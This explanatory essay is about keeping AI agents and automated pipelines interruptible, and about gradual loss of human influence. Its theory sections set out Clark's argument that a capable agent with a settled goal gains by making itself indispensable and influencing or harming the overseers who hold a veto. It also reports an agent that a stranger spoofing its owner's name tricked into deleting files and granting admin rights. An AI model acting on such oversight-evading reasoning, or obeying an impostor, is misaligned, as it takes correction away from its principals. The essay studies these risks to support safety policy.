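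Here $\alpha$ sets how fast the robot learns and $\gamma$ how much it values later rewards. The maximum is the value of the best action it could take next. If a person forces the robot to go inside, the formula still uses the value of finishing the trip, so the estimate for going outdoors stays near 10. A related method, Sarsa, uses the value of the action that actually follows, even a forced one, so it must be modified to be safely interruptible. The guarantee applies to what the robot learns in the long run, and it holds only if interruptions leave the robot enough chances to try every action.

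When several programs are learning, interrupting one can affect another. Suppose the retailer has a pricing program and an ordering program that both learn, and a buyer keeps halting the ordering program. The pricing program's data show only that saucepans run out after each price cut. It may learn to keep prices high, and continue to do so after the buyer stops interrupting.

El Mahdi El Mhamdi and colleagues studied this problem in *Dynamic Safe Interruptibility for Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2017). They required that interruptions never affect how the agents update their estimates, and found conditions that achieve this when each agent can observe the others' actions. These conditions aren't enough if each agent learns only from its own actions and rewards. But if the agents can detect when an interruption has happened, they can discard what they observed during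 it. In a pipeline, this would require one company's program to signal its interruptions to another's.

Even then, the people around the programs would learn from a halt. If a halt in March costs the pricing team its bonus, the team will remember this when somebody proposes another in June.

Neither paper settles who may stop the agent. In both, the interruption comes from outside the learning problem, and the mathematics is the same whether the person interrupting is the owner, a supplier or a thief. Perez describes a case in which a stranger fooled an agent just by using the same display name as its owner. On his orders, the agent deleted its files, gave him administrator rights and shut itself down. This agent was easy to stop, but its owner would presumably have preferred it to check who was asking.

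### What developers disclose about stopping

Customers may find little public information about how a product behaves when someone stops it. The 2025 AI Agent Index, compiled by Leon Staufer and colleagues, documents the technical and safety features of 30 deployed agents. Perez reports that 135 of its 240 safety-related entries contain no public information, and that the developers of 25 agents disclosed no internal safety results. He adds that most developers disclose almost nothing about oversight or stop features.

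An agent with a blank entry may still have a stop button, since developers may give business customers documents that they don't publish, or may not have thought some features worth describing. But a retailer that buys an ordering agent needs to know whether a halt cancels its pending orders, leaves them in a queue or lets them go through. If the agent works with the agents of thirty suppliers, the retailer needs to know this about each of those agents too before it can decide what to switch off first.

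## From hard to stop to gradual loss of human influence

If the kitchen retailer never works out how to stop its ordering agent, it may go bankrupt, but its customers can shop elsewhere. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue that people could permanently lose their influence over the economy, culture and the state through many small steps like the retailer's. Their argument doesn't require a sudden jump in what AI can do, or any AI system that seeks power.

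### Why institutions have served people

Their first premise is that economies, cultures and governments broadly give people what they want. They don't claim these systems are just, and point out that human trafficking is still a widespread industry. But they think even this rough alignment has causes that AI could remove.

People exert explicit control when they vote, boycott a company or go on strike. Kulveit and colleagues think institutions' dependence on human labour and thought may matter more, though it is less visible. Consumer spending makes up about 70% of American GDP, and for over a century about 60% of GDP has gone to pay for labour. A customer can reliably buy a cup of coffee because farmers, drivers and baristas want wages, even if none of them cares whether she gets it. She can afford it because somebody pays her for her work too.

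States also depend on people, who pay taxes, serve as soldiers and staff the offices. A government that needs skilled workers has a reason to build schools, and one that orders the police to fire on a crowd has to consider that officers may refuse. Kulveit and colleagues contrast this with "rentier states", which live largely on oil or similar income and have less need to listen to their citizens. In culture, ideas need people to spread them, so an ideology that ruins the communities that hold it tends to disappear with them. This limit is loose, since ideologies have driven people to genocide.

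The next premise is that AI removes the need for people. A calculator still needs someone to decide which sum to do, but AI may take over that decision as well. Besides competition, Kulveit and colleagues give several reasons why institutions would let this happen. A company can copy an AI worker but has to train each human one. Employers must follow wage, tax and safety rules for staff, and these hardly apply to software. And if young people expect a job to disappear, they stop training for it, which makes automating it more necessary. In a simplified model in the paper, wages rise for a while and then collapse before automation is complete, so workers couldn't take rising wages as a sign that they were safe.

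As institutions need people less, they face less pressure to serve them. AI may also make existing faults worse. For example, a media company that earns money from addictive videos already has an incentive that is bad for its viewers, and better software would help it act on that incentive more effectively.

### Richer, but with less influence

Kulveit and colleagues distinguish relative from absolute disempowerment. In relative disempowerment, people stay comfortable or even get richer, but they direct a shrinking share of economic activity. In absolute disempowerment, they struggle to meet basic needs.

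An invented example shows how systems that are hard to stop could lead to a gradual loss of human influence. Suppose people's own spending starts at 90% of an economy and grows by 2% a year. AI systems direct the rest towards their own operations, such as new computing centres, and that spending grows by 10% a year. Suppose also that land prices rise in line with total spending, and that people keep spending the same share of their budget on land.

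| Years from now | People's spending (now = 1) | People's share of all spending | Land they can afford (now = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 | 90% | 1.00 |
| 25 | 1.6 | 58% | 0.64 |
| 50 | 2.7 | 17% | 0.19 |
| 75 | 4.4 | 3% | 0.03 |

After 50 years people can buy 2.7 times as much of anything whose price hasn't changed, but only a fifth as much land. Kulveit and colleagues say AI systems might outbid people for land, energy and raw materials, while entertainment could remain cheap and plentiful. The result depends on the growth rates, and above all on the assumption that AI systems direct spending for purposes of their own, which critics of the paper dispute.

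### Why the losses might spread and become permanent

Kulveit and colleagues argue that relying on healthy institutions to rescue ailing ones would move the problem without solving it. Governments now depend on citizens for revenue. If governments taxed AI companies and shared out the money, citizens would depend on the government for their income at a time when it no longer needed their work. Citizens could try to keep the government in check by strengthening democracy, but voters get their opinions partly from a culture that AI systems increasingly produce. They could ask the state to regulate that culture, but this would give the state more power over what voters believe.

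Influence can also spread in harmful directions. The paper's example is the tobacco industry, which spent decades using its money to sway governments and public attitudes. This supports the claim that trouble in one area can spread to another, but many governments eventually restricted smoking, so it doesn't show that such influence keeps growing unchecked.

The argument that the loss of human influence would be permanent is mostly that people would lose their means of correcting it. Revolt has been a last resort against bad governments, and it works partly because soldiers and police may refuse orders. An automated security force wouldn't refuse, and good surveillance could stop a protest before it began. If AI systems write and interpret the laws, citizens may need AI help just to find out what they could challenge. Regimes that failed to support basic human needs have eventually collapsed,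 but a state that no longer depends on human work might not. The loss could also be hard to notice, since crime might fall and the economy grow while it happened. A country that held back on automation to protect its citizens' influence could end up weaker than countries that didn't.

These reasons are plausible, but none comes with an estimate of how strong the effect would be. Kulveit and colleagues describe the loss as "effectively irreversible" but say people can still intervene today.

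### What a hard-to-stop pipeline adds

Most of this argument explains why institutions might stop needing people. A pipeline that is hard to stop adds a reason why explicit control could fail even while people formally keep it. A vote or a board decision changes something only if somebody can carry it out. Suppose a parliament votes to have human officials decide disability claims again. If the benefits agency dismissed those officials ten years earlier, and hospitals and landlords now rely on its automatic payments, claims may continue to go through the pipeline for years much as before.

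This can happen long before AI outperforms people in general. The retailer lost its fallback when quite ordinary forecasting and ordering programs replaced its buyers. Automation also takes away people's bargaining power. Ten thousand benefits clerks can stop the payments by going on strike, so the agency has to listen to them. Once the pipeline pays the claims, the clerks lose this power, while the claimants still need the payments as much as ever.

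But one entrenched system, or even a hundred, is a long way from the disempowerment of humanity. At least five further premises have to hold:

1. Entrenched systems spread to most of the institutions that people's lives depend on.
2. Courts, rival firms, foreign governments and others who would normally correct a bad system fail to do so at about the same time.
3. The systems drift away from what people want. A city can't do without its sewers either, but hardly anyone feels disempowered by them.
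4. No group of people keeps control. If a few owners or officials can still redirect the systems, power has become concentrated, which may be terrible but is a different outcome.
5. People can't rebuild the skills and institutions they have lost, even over decades.

Someone who gave each of the five premises a 70% chance and treated them as independent would put the chance that all five are true at about 17%. But if losses in one area cause losses in others, the premises aren't independent. For instance, a government that depends on AI companies for revenue is less likely to correct them. In that case, 17% is too low for someone who accepts the individual figures. The retailer's story gives some support to the premises that systems become entrenched and that they drift, but none to the other three. If the retailer's pipeline orders far too many saucepans, rival shops and bankruptcy courts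 will deal with the consequences.

### What counts as losing control

How serious an entrenched pipeline is depends partly on what people mean by control. In *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026) complain that writers rarely define control before discussing its loss. They define it as the ability to set goals that are plausibly attainable but not a foregone conclusion, and to achieve them reliably. Control over the fields isn't enough for a farmer who can't cook, because the farmer will go hungry even after a great harvest.

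Control in this sense has four requirements. The person or group must be able to set and change goals. They need a working loop of sensing, deciding and intervening. Their means of intervention must be powerful and varied enough to deal with whatever gets in the way, which Chin and colleagues call "requisite variety". Finally, the parts of the system must pursue compatible goals. The supermarket manager who tried to block one dairy's milk could set a goal and see that he had missed it, but he lacked the requisite variety to achieve it.

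Chin and colleagues add that control is always relative to somebody and to a level of goals. The manager lost control over where the milk came from, but his customers could still choose whether to have milk for breakfast. On this view, people can lose control without any machine gaining it, because disruption alone may be enough. It can also happen with AI far less capable than a superintelligence.

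Stix and colleagues grade cases by how severe and persistent the harm is. They distinguish a "deviation" from a "bounded" loss of control and a "strict" one.

| | What people lose | How the degrees differ | Does a slow loss of influence count? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chin and colleagues | The ability to set goals and achieve them | By person or group, and by level of goal | Yes |
| Stix and colleagues | The ability to contain harm from AI systems | By severity and persistence | No, they exclude it as too uncertain |
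| Kulveit and colleagues | The ability to command resources and influence outcomes | Relative or absolute | Yes, it is the main subject |

Stix and colleagues' scale is probably the most useful for an official deciding whether an incident is an emergency, because an investigator can estimate severity and persistence. It would miss an agency that harms nobody badly this year but can no longer change its own rules. The definition in terms of goals covers that case, but it has trouble when AI-made culture gradually leads people to want whatever the system already provides. These people set goals and achieve them, so they would seem to be in control, but Kulveit and colleagues would count them as losing influence over their culture.

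### A similar end state from a single agent

In *The Veto Variable*, Clark (2026) describes much the same outcome, in which people keep formal authority that has no force, but his argument doesn't depend on competition or slow drift. He imagines one very capable agent that regards its goal as settled. As in the takeover argument, people's power to override the agent is a constant risk to that goal.

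In a simplified example, fully achieving the goal is worth 100 to the agent, and there is a 5% chance that people will step in, in which case it achieves nothing. The expected value is therefore 95. The agent does better by removing the chance of an override whenever doing so lowers the value of the outcome by less than 5.

An agent whose goal is human welfare could still try to make an override less likely. Its goal rules out killing people, because that would destroy what it is trying to promote, but it could, for example, make itself indispensable or influence the people who could order an override, without hurting anyone. Clark argues that even some harm to those people wouldn't deter it, because they are usually few. If 1,000 overseers hold the veto on behalf of 8 billion people whose welfare counts equally, reducing all 1,000 to zero welfare would lower the total by about one part in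 8 million. Under his assumptions, to deter the agent, the share of the population that holds the veto has to be at least as large as the share of the goal that the agent would gain by capturing them. For a gain of 5%, at least 400 million people would have to hold the veto.

These figures depend on the agent adding up welfare in this way, on the harm staying confined to the overseers, and on the agent seeing no value in correction. Clark says that, under certain conditions, an agent unsure of its goal would prefer to let people overrule it because they might know something it doesn't. He also says researchers disagree about how common agents with settled goals are, and that his argument shows the direction of an incentive but not its size.

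The retailer's programs don't represent the possibility of being switched off, so the argument doesn't apply to them. But it does make a more capable system harder to diagnose. Suppose a company finds after five years that it can't do without its AI agent. Managers may have decided on their own to dismiss the staff who knew the work, as at the retailer, or the agent may have steered them towards doing so. The accounts and staff lists might look the same in both cases, but rebuilding the old department would solve the problem only in the first.

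### What 1.5 million chatbot conversations show

Few studies have measured disempowerment of any kind. The largest so far, *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), covers 1.5 million consumer conversations with Anthropic's Claude from 12 to 19 December 2025. Two of its four authors work at Anthropic, and the other two co-wrote *Gradual Disempowerment*.

The study calls a person "situationally disempowered" to the extent that her beliefs are false, her value judgements aren't really her own, or her actions don't fit her values. A person's values are rarely clear from a transcript, so the study mostly measured whether a conversation had the potential to cause one of these things. One Claude model screened out irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones, and a stronger one rated the rest on a four-step scale from none to severe.

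Severe potential to distort a user's view of reality appeared in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. At that rate, 100 million conversations a day would include about 76,000 such conversations. In a typical case, a chatbot confirmed a user's belief in a conspiracy against him. Severe potential to distort value judgements or actions was rarer, though still above one in 10,000. Some conversations also contained signs that the harm had occurred, such as a user who regretted sending a message the chatbot had written. Signs of distorted beliefs appeared in 0.048% of conversations and signs of distorted actions in 0.018%, but there were none of distorted value judgements. Sharma and colleagues regard these rates as lower bounds, because people who regret taking a chatbot's advice may never go back to tell it.

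The rates depended heavily on the topic. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had at least moderate potential for one of the three distortions, compared with less than 1% of those about software development, which made up about 40% of use. The ratings are approximate. More than 95% of the model's ratings were within one step of a human's on a four-step scale, but "mild" and "moderate" are only one step apart.

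The study provides little evidence about institutions. A benefits agency can lose the ability to change its own rules even if none of its staff holds a false belief, and a country of mildly deluded citizens may still have working courts and elections. Software work, where AI is replacing human effort fastest, looks almost harmless in the study because few of its decisions express anyone's personal values. The study also deliberately excludes the loss of skills unless people need them to see the world accurately or act on their values, so it wouldn't count the retailer's missing buyers. It is also limited to one company's chatbot over one week.

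In the feedback data studied by Sharma and colleagues, users gave a thumbs-up more often than average to conversations with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment. A company that trains or selects its models by such ratings could therefore make the problem worse without intending to. The share of these conversations in the feedback data also rose between late 2024 and late 2025, but the researchers can't say why, and the kind of people who send feedback may have changed. They suggest a possible link to institutions, in which teams of people and AI outcompete people working alone while producing work that reflects human values less well, but they don't test this.

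### Owners and voters

*Gradual disempowerment*, a profile by the career advice organisation 80,000 Hours, describes the likelihood of these scenarios as very uncertain. Its reasons for doubt include that advanced AI may help solve the problem and that AI systems that aren't scheming may be unlikely to cause a catastrophe. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a set of rough notes on the paper, develops both points in much more detail.

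The notes accept that wages may disappear but argue that people would still receive nearly all income. If AI systems can't own property, all income goes to the owners of capital, who are people. If AI systems did earn wages, competition between them might push those wages down to the cost of running them, because companies can quickly build more computers. Governments could tax whatever was left. People's share of income in the earlier table would therefore stay near 100%. A small number of people might own nearly everything, so the notes argue that there is a serious risk of concentrated power, but not of all humans losing power.

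The objection is strong against the paper's argument that lost wages lead to lost economic influence, which explains little about how AI systems would come to own anything. But income isn't the same as control. The retailer's shareholders own the whole pipeline and receive its profits, yet they can't stop its saucepan purchases by Thursday. Ownership also depends on a state to enforce it. Kulveit and colleagues cite an essay in which Beren Millidge points out that England's landed aristocracy lost power to entrepreneurs during the industrial revolution, despite starting with most of the wealth. That precedent is only partly helpful, because the power went to other people.

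The comparison with rentier states suggests that governments listen less to citizens whose taxes they don't need. Norway has remained a democracy despite its large oil revenues, but it was one before it found oil and still taxes its workers. Institutions that citizens built while the state needed them may therefore outlast that need, at least for some decades. Whether a vote would still change anything also depends on whether officials can redirect the systems they are nominally in charge of.

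### Advisers that tell the truth

*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* also makes Christiano and Shulman's objection to the Production Web, that honest AI advisers would warn the few people in charge in time for them to prevent their own downfall. Its guess is that the disempowerment of all humans after researchers solve technical alignment is about a tenth as likely as extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI.

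The notes add that the thesis needs AI to be misaligned to an intermediate degree. Badly misaligned systems would pose the danger of an ordinary takeover, while well-aligned ones would warn people and help them. This intermediate state may not last, because millions of AI systems would be working on alignment during the same years. The notes acknowledge that it could last if, for instance, people learned how to build truthful AI and chose not to.

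A warning also does little good if acting on it is expensive. People raised doubts about the legality of Robodebt before the Australian Cabinet adopted it, but it still ran for years. An honest adviser might tell the retailer in its first month that it will one day regret dismissing its buyers, but the chief executive would have to weigh that warning against a rival's lower prices.

The same notes give the best account of how warnings could fail, in a scenario meant as the strongest version of the thesis. In this scenario, about twenty companies develop advanced AI, and hundreds more adapt and sell it. People find it profitable to give their systems more freedom, and they adopt beliefs that justify doing so. They come to prefer assistants that play down the long-term risks. Some people still want the truth, but they tend to use AI less and found fewer AI companies, so their share of the economy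 shrinks. Honest advice remains available, but the people who would act on it have less and less influence. The finding that users give higher ratings to some disempowering conversations loosely fits this scenario.

There is also a disagreement about values. The notes argue that people are often selfish and incompetent, and that refusing to hand decisions to well-aligned AI could be a grave mistake. The 80,000 Hours profile likewise mentions futures that look like disempowerment but in which people flourish under benevolent AI management. Kulveit and colleagues would still consider it a great loss if people could no longer direct the future. Much of the disagreement would disappear if people could hand over a task, see how it went and take the decisions back, but an entrenched pipeline removes that option even when it works well.

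### Time to react

A slow process gives people time to notice and respond. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* argues that people will understand the problem much better once it is under way, will have powerful AI to help them, and in the worst case will all have a very strong motive to act. It suggests postponing most of the work until then and focusing now on sudden dangers that would leave no time to react.

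Governments have sometimes stopped things that people profited from or relied on. Britain abolished slavery in most of its colonies in 1833, although powerful people profited from it. The government paid the slave owners £20 million in compensation. In 1987, governments agreed to phase out the chemicals that were damaging the ozone layer, even though refrigerators around the world depended on them. In 2026, the Pentagon replaced Claude in about seven months, during a war.

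Kulveit and colleagues answer cases like the first by arguing that institutions have changed radically before, but always needed people, who could therefore put pressure on them. Enslaved people in Jamaica, for example, held a mass strike and revolt shortly before abolition. The ozone agreement is harder to explain this way, since no strike or uprising forced it. It was feasible because industry could develop substitutes at a bearable cost. The Pentagon's substitutes were other AI models, so its case doesn't show that an institution could return to human work.

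The advice to wait faces Collingridge's dilemma, in which a problem becomes harder to correct as people come to understand it. Waiting makes sense only if understanding grows faster than the difficulty of correction. It is likely to be a mistake when the loss is something like a trained workforce, which a company can dismiss in a month but may need ten years to replace.

### A thesis that is hard to test

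The argument appeared again at a machine-learning conference as *Position* (2025), a position paper, which defends a view rather than reporting an experiment. One difficulty in testing the argument is that relative disempowerment could look like prosperity for decades, so growth, falling crime and satisfied citizens could occur whether the argument is right or wrong.

Kulveit and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has an outside reference point for measuring how well a society serves its members. They propose tracking quantities such as the share of GDP that AI produces, the share of major corporate decisions made mainly by AI systems, and the complexity of legislation. All of these could rise while people's influence stayed the same. For example, a minister who uses AI to draft a law may get exactly the law she wanted. The paper lists the difference between helping people and displacing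 them as an open research question.

Parts of the argument can be tested more directly. Researchers could record decisions by boards, courts and parliaments to change an automated process, and measure how long each took to have any effect. If the delays didn't grow as automation deepened, that would cast serious doubt on the claim that pipelines weaken explicit control. Researchers could also compare regions where wages make up very different shares of income, to see whether governments respond less to what voters want where the share is low. A long fall in that share without any loss of responsiveness would count against the view that states serve people mainly because they need them. Neither test would settle whether a loss of influence is permanent, because that would take a very long time to observe.

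## How to keep a pipeline interruptible

The kitchen retailer can make its pipeline easier to stop before anyone settles the argument about humanity's future influence. Most of the useful measures are old and come from trading floors, refineries and airlines. Each measure addresses only one cause of the difficulty. For example, a retailer that has dismissed its buyers will still run out of saucepans when it switches the pipeline off, even if the off-switch works well.

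### One owner and one map

The retailer's four department heads each control a quarter of the chain, so someone needs to be responsible for all of it. This owner should be able to refuse new connections and halt existing ones. She also needs a small table recording which of the four programs can trigger which others.

| Component | Acts when | Can trigger | If it stops |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pricing program | The warehouse is too full, or a rival changes its prices | Sales, and so a new forecast | The shop sells at the last price |
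| Forecasting model | New sales data arrive | Orders | Ordering stops too |
| Ordering program | The forecast exceeds the stock | Deliveries and invoices | Suppliers still deliver earlier orders |
| Finance program | Invoice, order and delivery note match | Bank payments | Suppliers wait for their money |

Read together, the rows show the pricing loop, which no department head could have seen from a single row.

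Stix and colleagues recommend a similar exercise for AI systems in important settings. They want organisations to trace how a failure could spread through connected systems, and to give each system only the permissions its task requires. To keep permissions that narrow, the owner should also record each time a program gains new ones and review a year's worth of these changes together, because each will have looked reasonable on its own.

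Giving a pipeline an owner means paying a salary and accepting a delay whenever a department wants to connect something. The evidence that this helps is thin. *From Assistance to Agency* warns that unclear authority between an AI agent and the engineer on call can delay the response to an incident or lead the two to work against each other, but it calls for research on the problem rather than reporting a tested solution. The owner also needs the power to block connections and halt the pipeline, or they will be blamed for problems they couldn't stop.

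### Limits and automatic pauses

On 1 August 2012 the American broker Knight Capital started using new trading software, which a technician had failed to copy to one of its eight servers. That server ran old code and sent unintended orders. In about 45 minutes Knight made some 4 million trades while trying to fill 212 customer orders, and it lost more than $460 million. According to the Securities and Exchange Commission's 2013 order against the firm, Knight's computers had sent staff 97 emails about the error before the market opened, and nobody acted on them. After trading began, engineers removed the new code from the other seven servers, which made the problem worse. The Commission faulted Knight for having no control that compared its growing position with a limit for the whole firm.

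A limit on the rate of spending bounds the damage even if nobody is paying attention. If a company can bear a loss $B$ and would need $D$ days to notice a fault, it can let a program commit at most

$$c = \frac{B}{D}$$

per day. The retailer normally orders €50,000 of stock a day. If its owner can accept €225,000 of bad orders and expects to notice them within three days, the limit is €75,000. A fault that would have ordered €1 million of saucepans a day then costs €225,000 instead of €3 million. The retailer pays for this in December, when real demand might reach €120,000 a day and a buyer has to approve the other €45,000.

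Rate limits can also prevent uses that nobody anticipated. O'Brien and colleagues imagine an AI developer that raises the number of requests customers may send each hour. Agents that used to stall after a few minutes become practical, and some people use them to destabilise a small country's government. The developer then restores the old limit for most customers.

A spending limit won't catch a problem that builds slowly. If the retailer orders €55,000 of stock a day and sells €50,000, the warehouse fills up without setting off an alarm. The owner therefore also needs a trigger based on the result, such as pausing new orders whenever the warehouse holds more than 60 days' sales. The pause should freeze prices as well. The Flash Crash showed that a pause can steady a market when it covers everyone's trading, but can do harm when firms stop trading individually.

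Traders can also react to the pause itself. In January 2016 China introduced a rule that halted share trading for 15 minutes after a 5% fall and for the rest of the day after a 7% fall. The rule closed the market early twice in its first four days. The regulator concluded that investors were hurrying to sell before the next halt, and suspended the rule. The retailer's fixed rules wouldn't react this way, but a program that learns might place its orders early each morning so that they go through before the daily limit is reached.

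### Another way to do the work

The stopping rule from the discussion of dependence can also put a price on a fallback. In that example a fault would do €30 million of harm, and stopping the programs would cost €6 million with buyers on the staff and €121 million without. Only the company with buyers would stop, so keeping them saves €24 million whenever such a fault occurs. More generally, if $k$ is the yearly cost of the fallback, $p$ the yearly chance of a fault, $H$ the harm from letting it run, and $C_0$ and $C_1$ the costs of stopping without and with the fallback, it pays to keep the fallback when

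$$k < p\,\bigl[\min(H, C_0) - \min(H, C_1)\bigr].$$

If the buyers cost €1.2 million a year, they are worth keeping as long as the chance of a serious fault is above 5% a year. But if four fifths of the harm falls on people outside the company, the company counts only €6 million of it. The right-hand side then drops to zero, and the company has no financial reason to keep a fallback.

Buyers who never place an order will lose the skill, so they need practice to be able to take over from the pipeline. For the same reason, the US Federal Aviation Administration urged airlines in 2013 to let pilots fly by hand more often. The retailer could have its buyers do all the ordering by hand for one day each month. They will work more slowly and make more mistakes that day, which is why managers tend to cancel such exercises when business is good.

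The fallback needn't replace everything. Perez proposes that hospitals, banks and utilities be required to maintain a defined minimum service during an AI failure, such as sorting patients by urgency or authorising payments. The retailer might need only two buyers who can keep the 200 best-selling products in stock, rather than the whole department it used to have. A second software vendor would shorten the wait for a full replacement, but it would require another contract and wouldn't fix the pricing loop.

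### The stop procedure

A written procedure lets people act without first working out how the chain fits together. Suppose the warehouse is overfull and the owner decides to stop the pipeline while the retailer has €350,000 of orders it hasn't yet paid for.

1. Block new commitments. The owner lowers the limit for orders without a buyer's approval from €5,000 to zero, so that every order waits for a person. She freezes prices, and leaves the connection to the suppliers running.
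2. Let the safe ones finish. About €150,000 of the orders are for goods the shop needs anyway, and they go ahead. Staff send cancellations for the other €200,000 while the connection still works, and accept that some lorries will arrive regardless.
3. Revoke payment authority. The finance program loses its right to pay. A clerk pays the approved invoices by hand.
4. Switch to the fallback. The buyers order the 200 best-selling products and ignore the rest.
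5. Keep the logs. Before anybody resets a machine, the IT department copies every program's records to storage that the programs can't change. Then it closes the supplier connection.
6. Restart on stated conditions. Somebody must have found the cause and tested the repair against the saved records, and the stock must be back below 60 days' sales. The IT department deletes any orders that have queued up, since they would otherwise all go out at once. For two weeks the daily limit is half the usual one. The person who signs the restart has no bonus that depends on it.

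What the owner shuts off first depends on the fault. If she suspects theft, she revokes payment authority first, because payments are harder to recover than goods. If an AI agent places the orders, it may try another route when one is blocked, so she has to block orders and payments at the same time and ask the suppliers to refuse anything the agent sends.

Outsiders have to agree to their part beforehand. The suppliers must know who can cancel an order by phone. O'Brien and colleagues similarly advise AI developers to write possible restrictions into their contracts, so that customers expect them. The retailer could also negotiate a two-day period in which it may cancel any order freely. At €50,000 a day, that would make €100,000 of the €350,000 recoverable without a dispute, but the goods might arrive two days later, so the retailer would need more spare stock.

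There is some evidence, from a single case, that preparation works. After the death at Davis station, Boston's transit authority ran a campaign telling riders to use the escalator stop buttons. According to Perez, when the same escalator trapped another rider in July 2026, somebody stopped it within about two minutes, compared with more than twenty the first time. He also cites a study of airline pilots, who must break off a landing if the approach is unstable but do so in only about 3% of such approaches, despite having the authority, the training and a clear rule. So a company should probably make the first step of its procedure automatic and leave the later ones to people.

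### What the law requires now

Perez examined forty laws, standards and company policies on AI. Seven contain a binding duty or power to stop something, but none fully sets out how to coordinate a stop, what to preserve or when to restart. Some have little to do with dangerous systems, such as a Californian law that requires an AI provider to revoke a customer's licence within 96 hours if the customer has removed the software's ability to label AI-made content. Only the laws of the European Union, South Korea and Vietnam provide for stopping an AI system while it is running.

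Under Article 14 of the EU's AI Act, the provider of a high-risk system must build it so that a human overseer can interrupt it with "a 'stop' button or a similar procedure" that brings it to a safe state. Article 26 requires the deployer, the organisation that uses the system, to monitor it. If the deployer has reason to think that even correct use presents a risk, it must suspend use and inform the provider or distributor and the authorities. Perez points out that the Act doesn't define a safe state and that no public authority may press the button. The Act also doesn't specify which firm switches off what first.

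Neither duty applies yet. An amending law moved the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 for some systems and 2 August 2028 for others, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The retailer's ordering program wouldn't count as high-risk in any case, but software that decides who receives welfare payments generally would.

The United States has no comparable law. Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced the AI Kill Switch Act on 23 July 2026, two days after OpenAI disclosed its part in the attack on Hugging Face. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) reports that on 26 November the bill was still in the House Homeland Security Committee. Lieu, whom House Democrats had just elected to their leadership, wanted it passed before the Congress ended.

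Anadolu Agency's *What is the US AI Kill Switch Act* explains that the bill would require large developers to be able to limit, suspend or shut down their systems. The government wouldn't have a switch of its own, but the Homeland Security secretary could order developers to act after certain incidents, such as an AI system sabotaging an instruction to shut down, or unintended conduct that causes ten deaths or $100 million of damage. The order would have to be proportionate, and the company would have to preserve the model and its records. These rules would apply to systems that took more than $100 million of computing to develop and earn at least $500 million a year.

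The bill might not cover the attack that prompted it, since a covered incident has to happen outside structured testing, according to Broadband Breakfast. The bill would also do little about pipelines. It could require developers to move customers to a backup system or an earlier model, which would make it easier to stop a bad model but keep the customers' pipelines running.

### Perez's two layers

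Perez's own proposal has one layer to make stops possible and another for when stops fail. To make stops possible, he would require every firm in a position to halt an agent to maintain the means to do so. A plan agreed before deployment would bind all of these firms. An agency could order cloud companies and other infrastructure operators to interrupt a specified activity if serious harm were imminent. Outside evaluators would have a legal right to inspect models and contest a developer's findings, because the developer usually knows the most about the danger but also has the most to lose from a stop.

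He uses the Conficker worm, a malicious program that spread between computers from November 2008, to explain why a binding plan is needed. Security companies and the organisations that run internet addresses formed a group to contain it. A participant later said that the group couldn't force its members to do anything, because they would leave.

In case a stop fails, Perez proposes hand-operated controls on equipment that an agent runs, copies of essential records that the agent can't reach, and the minimum service already mentioned. He would also delay the final effect of some dangerous actions, for instance by holding a transfer before it settles. Such delays would leave less to undo after a stop, but they will be unpopular in businesses that automated for speed. He would limit them to actions whose possible harm justifies the wait.

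### Why one firm can't do it alone

A firm has reason to pay for remedies that protect its own money, such as a spending limit. It has much less reason to pay for remedies that mainly protect other people, and if it does, rivals that don't can undercut it. A rule requiring every bank to keep a tested fallback removes this disadvantage, as the binding agreement did in the game with ten firms.

The best-known proposals of 2026 deal with how fast companies develop AI. *Pacing the Frontier*, a July 2026 statement by 1,293 employees of leading AI companies, calls for an international capacity to deliberately slow automated AI development. The statement isn't binding, even on the companies whose leaders signed it.

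In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, went further in his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He proposed placing independent evaluators inside the laboratories, with the same access as employees and a right to publish, and setting checkpoints, levels of capability that the laboratories would agree not to pass until they had met certain conditions. The heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind endorsed the essay the same day, but only Anthropic and OpenAI committed to the evaluators, and nobody committed to a checkpoint. Perez notes that the arrangement would depend on contracts, so a laboratory might be able to end it when the evaluators become inconvenient.

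Later that month, President Trump and executives of six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement that each company should have internal controls, an internal team, an outside auditor and a board committee to oversee its AI. Trump called it "morally binding", and according to Perez it does not mention halting a system. The kitchen retailer would be no better able to stop its ordering program even if everyone kept all three sets of promises.

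Antitrust law makes the checkpoints harder to agree on. Competitors who agree to delay products may be breaking American law even if they mean well. In 1978 the Supreme Court rejected a ban on competitive bidding among professional engineers, despite their argument that price competition would lead to unsafe work. A commitment to admit evaluators raises less of a problem because a laboratory can do it whatever its rivals do, whereas a checkpoint is useful only if the others wait too. In August, Anthropic asked for a "lawful, verifiable, effective mechanism" for coordinated pacing.

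Companies may lobby together for a law that slows all of them, and Congress could exempt safety agreements from antitrust rules. But established firms could use an exemption to delay cheaper products or keep newcomers out, so it would have to be narrow, and someone from outside the industry would have to supervise the talks.

### Stopping too much

Most automatic pauses will be false alarms. Suppose a monitoring rule catches 90% of real faults but also pauses the pipeline on 1% of normal days, and a real fault begins on one day in a thousand. Over 1,000 days, the rule will pause the pipeline about eleven times, and only about one of those pauses will catch a real fault. If catching a fault saves €225,000, the rule is still worth having as long as a false pause costs less than about €20,000. Holding saucepan orders for four hours costs much less than that, but closing the online shop for a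 day could cost more.

People also learn to explain alarms away. In 2014, control room staff at a DuPont chemical plant in La Porte, Texas, received several high-pressure alarms. They blamed a familiar problem with condensed water in the pipes, but the cause was methyl mercaptan, a toxic chemical whose release killed four workers.

Other people misuse stops on purpose. Perez mentions a railway operator that counted 219 deliberate false alarms in one year. In 2017 investigators found software that attackers had built to reprogram the safety shutdown system at a Saudi petrochemical plant. They found it only because it accidentally shut the plant down. Perez therefore wants every system to verify who is giving a stop command, using equipment that the agent can't influence. Verification takes time, though, and the person nearest the danger may not have a password. The retailer could let any warehouse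 worker hold new orders for four hours and require the owner's approval for anything longer.

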